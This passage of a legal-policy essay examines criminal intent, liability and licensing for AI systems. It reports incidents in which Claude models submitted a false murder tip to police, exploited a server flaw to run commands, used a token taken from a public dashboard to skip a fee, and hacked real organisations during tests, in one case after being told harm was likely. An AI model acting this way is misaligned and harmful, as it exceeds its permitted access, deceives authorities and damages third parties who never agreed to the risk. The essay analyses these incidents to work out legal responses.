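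Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted extensive further training meant to restore that knowledge. This looks promising for biology, where the dangerous material is fairly separate from the rest. It would be much harder for hacking, because a model that cannot recognise a flaw in a program is also bad at writing programs.

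### When nobody intended the harm

Intent-based offences assume that somebody has a plan. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which its Claude models did things nobody had asked for on real websites.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description, and submitted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled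 out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Other cases looked more like break-ins. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis but could not reach it, so it found a flaw in the server's software and ran commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

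A person who invented a sighting to mislead detectives would be lying, but Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. No employee wanted a false tip or knew about it. The instructions were careless, but carelessness is not usually a crime.

The fault is harder to classify in the more serious incidents that Anthropic had reported earlier. In four hacking tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions wrongly described a simulation without internet access, when the models were online. A human tester who honestly believed those instructions would have a good defence. But Anthropic found that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked it,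 which would be recklessness in a person.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

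In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) describes an earlier case, the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project in which a program bought random items from illegal online markets, including ecstasy. The prosecutor first wanted to bring charges, but dropped the matter once satisfied that nobody was going to sell or take the tablets. The program had no purpose that a court could examine, so the prosecutor looked at what the people around it meant to do with the drugs.

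### Holding people to an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intent, companies could escape it by giving work to machines that have none. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also propose that where the law would normally require proof of a person's purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts instead judge whether the people who designed and ran the program acted reasonably.

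One argument is that the law requires a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom. If people could go to prison for an innocent mistake, they would avoid saying and doing many worthwhile things. A program has no freedom to protect, so on this view there is no reason to give it the benefit of that rule.

On this approach, Anthropic would have to answer for the false tip. A program that performs tasks on random web pages will come across forms, and a reasonable company would have limited which ones it could submit. Holding the company responsible seems right if the consequence is compensation or a fine. It would be unfair if the consequence were prison, because the person imprisoned would be a human engineer, whose freedom does need protecting. Ayres and Balkin mostly discuss defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money, so this objection applies mainly to extending their idea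 to serious crime.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that courts have never observed anyone's mind directly. Juries infer intention from conduct, and courts convict companies, which have no minds. The law can therefore treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind it, without making the AI a legal person.

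This works only if the conduct can be attributed to somebody. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have acted through humans whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes act without any such person. If Callum's model kept attacking clinics from rented computers after he died, no court could usefully attribute its conduct to anybody.

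O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that companies instead design AI agents to obey the law. They expect agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. A duty to design agents this way requires no theory of what a program intends, and it could have stopped Mythos 5 from avoiding the fee. It would have helped less in the hacking tests, where the models' instructions described the targets as simulated, and it would not help with a copy whose owner had trained away its obedience to the law.

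### Can a program have an intention?

Some computer scientists think intent can be usefully defined. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends an outcome if a different action would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

They use the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the garage is worth £20,000 to Bob and the insurance pays £50,000, so the fire leaves him £30,000 better off. If he were certain to receive the £50,000 anyway, he would be better off leaving the garage standing, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire to gain the £30,000, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

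The distinction between possession and intent can be applied to a program without looking inside it. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, that the user might be having a heart attack and was wondering whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. GPT-4 had therefore been aiming to get help to the user.

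Another test gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the extra sentence named the explosive and made the danger more obvious than because it had originally intended to teach the user bomb-making, as the result taken literally implies. The method works only if the experimenter can change one fact and nothing else, which is difficult because any change in wording can affect the model's response.

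The distinction could still help with cases like the false tip. Researchers could run the task again and tell the model that detectives already had the same information. If the model still filled in the form, misleading them was probably not its aim.

Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out virtually certain side effects, which an English jury may treat as intended under *Woollin*. Ashton includes them because he thinks algorithms are more likely to do harm by carelessly pursuing another goal than by aiming at it. He also defines *ulterior intent*, which here corresponds to further intent. A program has it if there is a foreseeable situation in which it would intend a crime, and it is already committed to acting if that situation arises.

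This is the closest thing to possession with intent for a machine, but it covers far too much, because almost any large model will do something illegal in response to some request. A company that released a program with such a commitment might be involved in a crime on the first day, before anything had gone wrong, and Ashton expects this to cause unforeseen problems. The definitions are more useful as evidence about people. If a company's own tests showed that its program was aiming at fraud, the company could hardly claim later that it didn't know.

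### Restricted release as a private licence

Companies have begun to decide for themselves who may have the most capable models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, which it said was too powerful to release widely. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

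This arrangement resembles a firearms licence in that someone checks who the applicants are and why they want access, and can later revoke it. Revoking access to a model is easier than confiscating a gun because the model stays on computers the company controls. Defenders also get a head start, though in this case it lasted only about two months.

The weaknesses come from the licence being private. The company that decides who is trustworthy is also the seller, and applicants it rejects cannot appeal to a court. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model more than a bank does but be less likely to get it. Rivals can ignore the arrangement. The American government has not gone much further. An executive order in June only asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing before release, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's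 AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

Safeguards on a public model have to infer intent from the request alone. Suppose users make a million requests about software flaws, and 1,000 of them are malicious. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 2% of the others would stop 900 malicious requests and 19,980 innocent ones, so about 96% of the blocked requests would be innocent. That error rate would be far too high for criminal convictions, which can send people to prison, but it is tolerable for a filter because a wrongly blocked programmer loses only an answer.

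Neither measure covers what happens inside the company. For their hacking tests, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute switched off the safeguards that protected the public, so the incidents with Mythos 5 happened without them.

### Which rule suits which danger

| Danger | Most suitable rule |
|---|---|
| A tool with no lawful use worth protecting, such as a generator of child abuse images | Outright ban |
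| A model that could help one person to kill thousands | Licence before release, and no published weights |
| A person who obtains or adapts an ordinary model for a crime | Intent-based offence |
| A general-purpose model whose misuse does limited damage | Liability after harm |
| An AI agent that does something its owner never intended | Liability after harm, with a duty to report incidents |

An outright ban works only when almost everybody who has the tool intends harm. Callum's adapted model nearly meets that condition, but security researchers need to study programs like his, so an offence that depends on his purpose is fairer. A maximum sentence of two years is too low for somebody preparing an attack on a hospital, and Parliament could raise it without affecting anyone who is merely curious.

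Liability after harm suits ordinary models, because their developers can usually pay for limited damage. Some disasters would cause more damage than any developer could pay for, so the most dangerous models need a licence. Officials will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but that seems acceptable when a model could help someone to spread a disease.

A model that finds software flaws is the hardest case because the same ability makes it dangerous and useful. It is probably best to release such a model in stages, first to defenders, then to the public in a version that runs on the developer's own computers with safeguards. The developer would publish the weights only after software makers had had time to fix the flaws the model could find. Anthropic roughly followed the first two stages. A regulator should set the conditions for release so that they also bind companies that would prefer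 not to wait.
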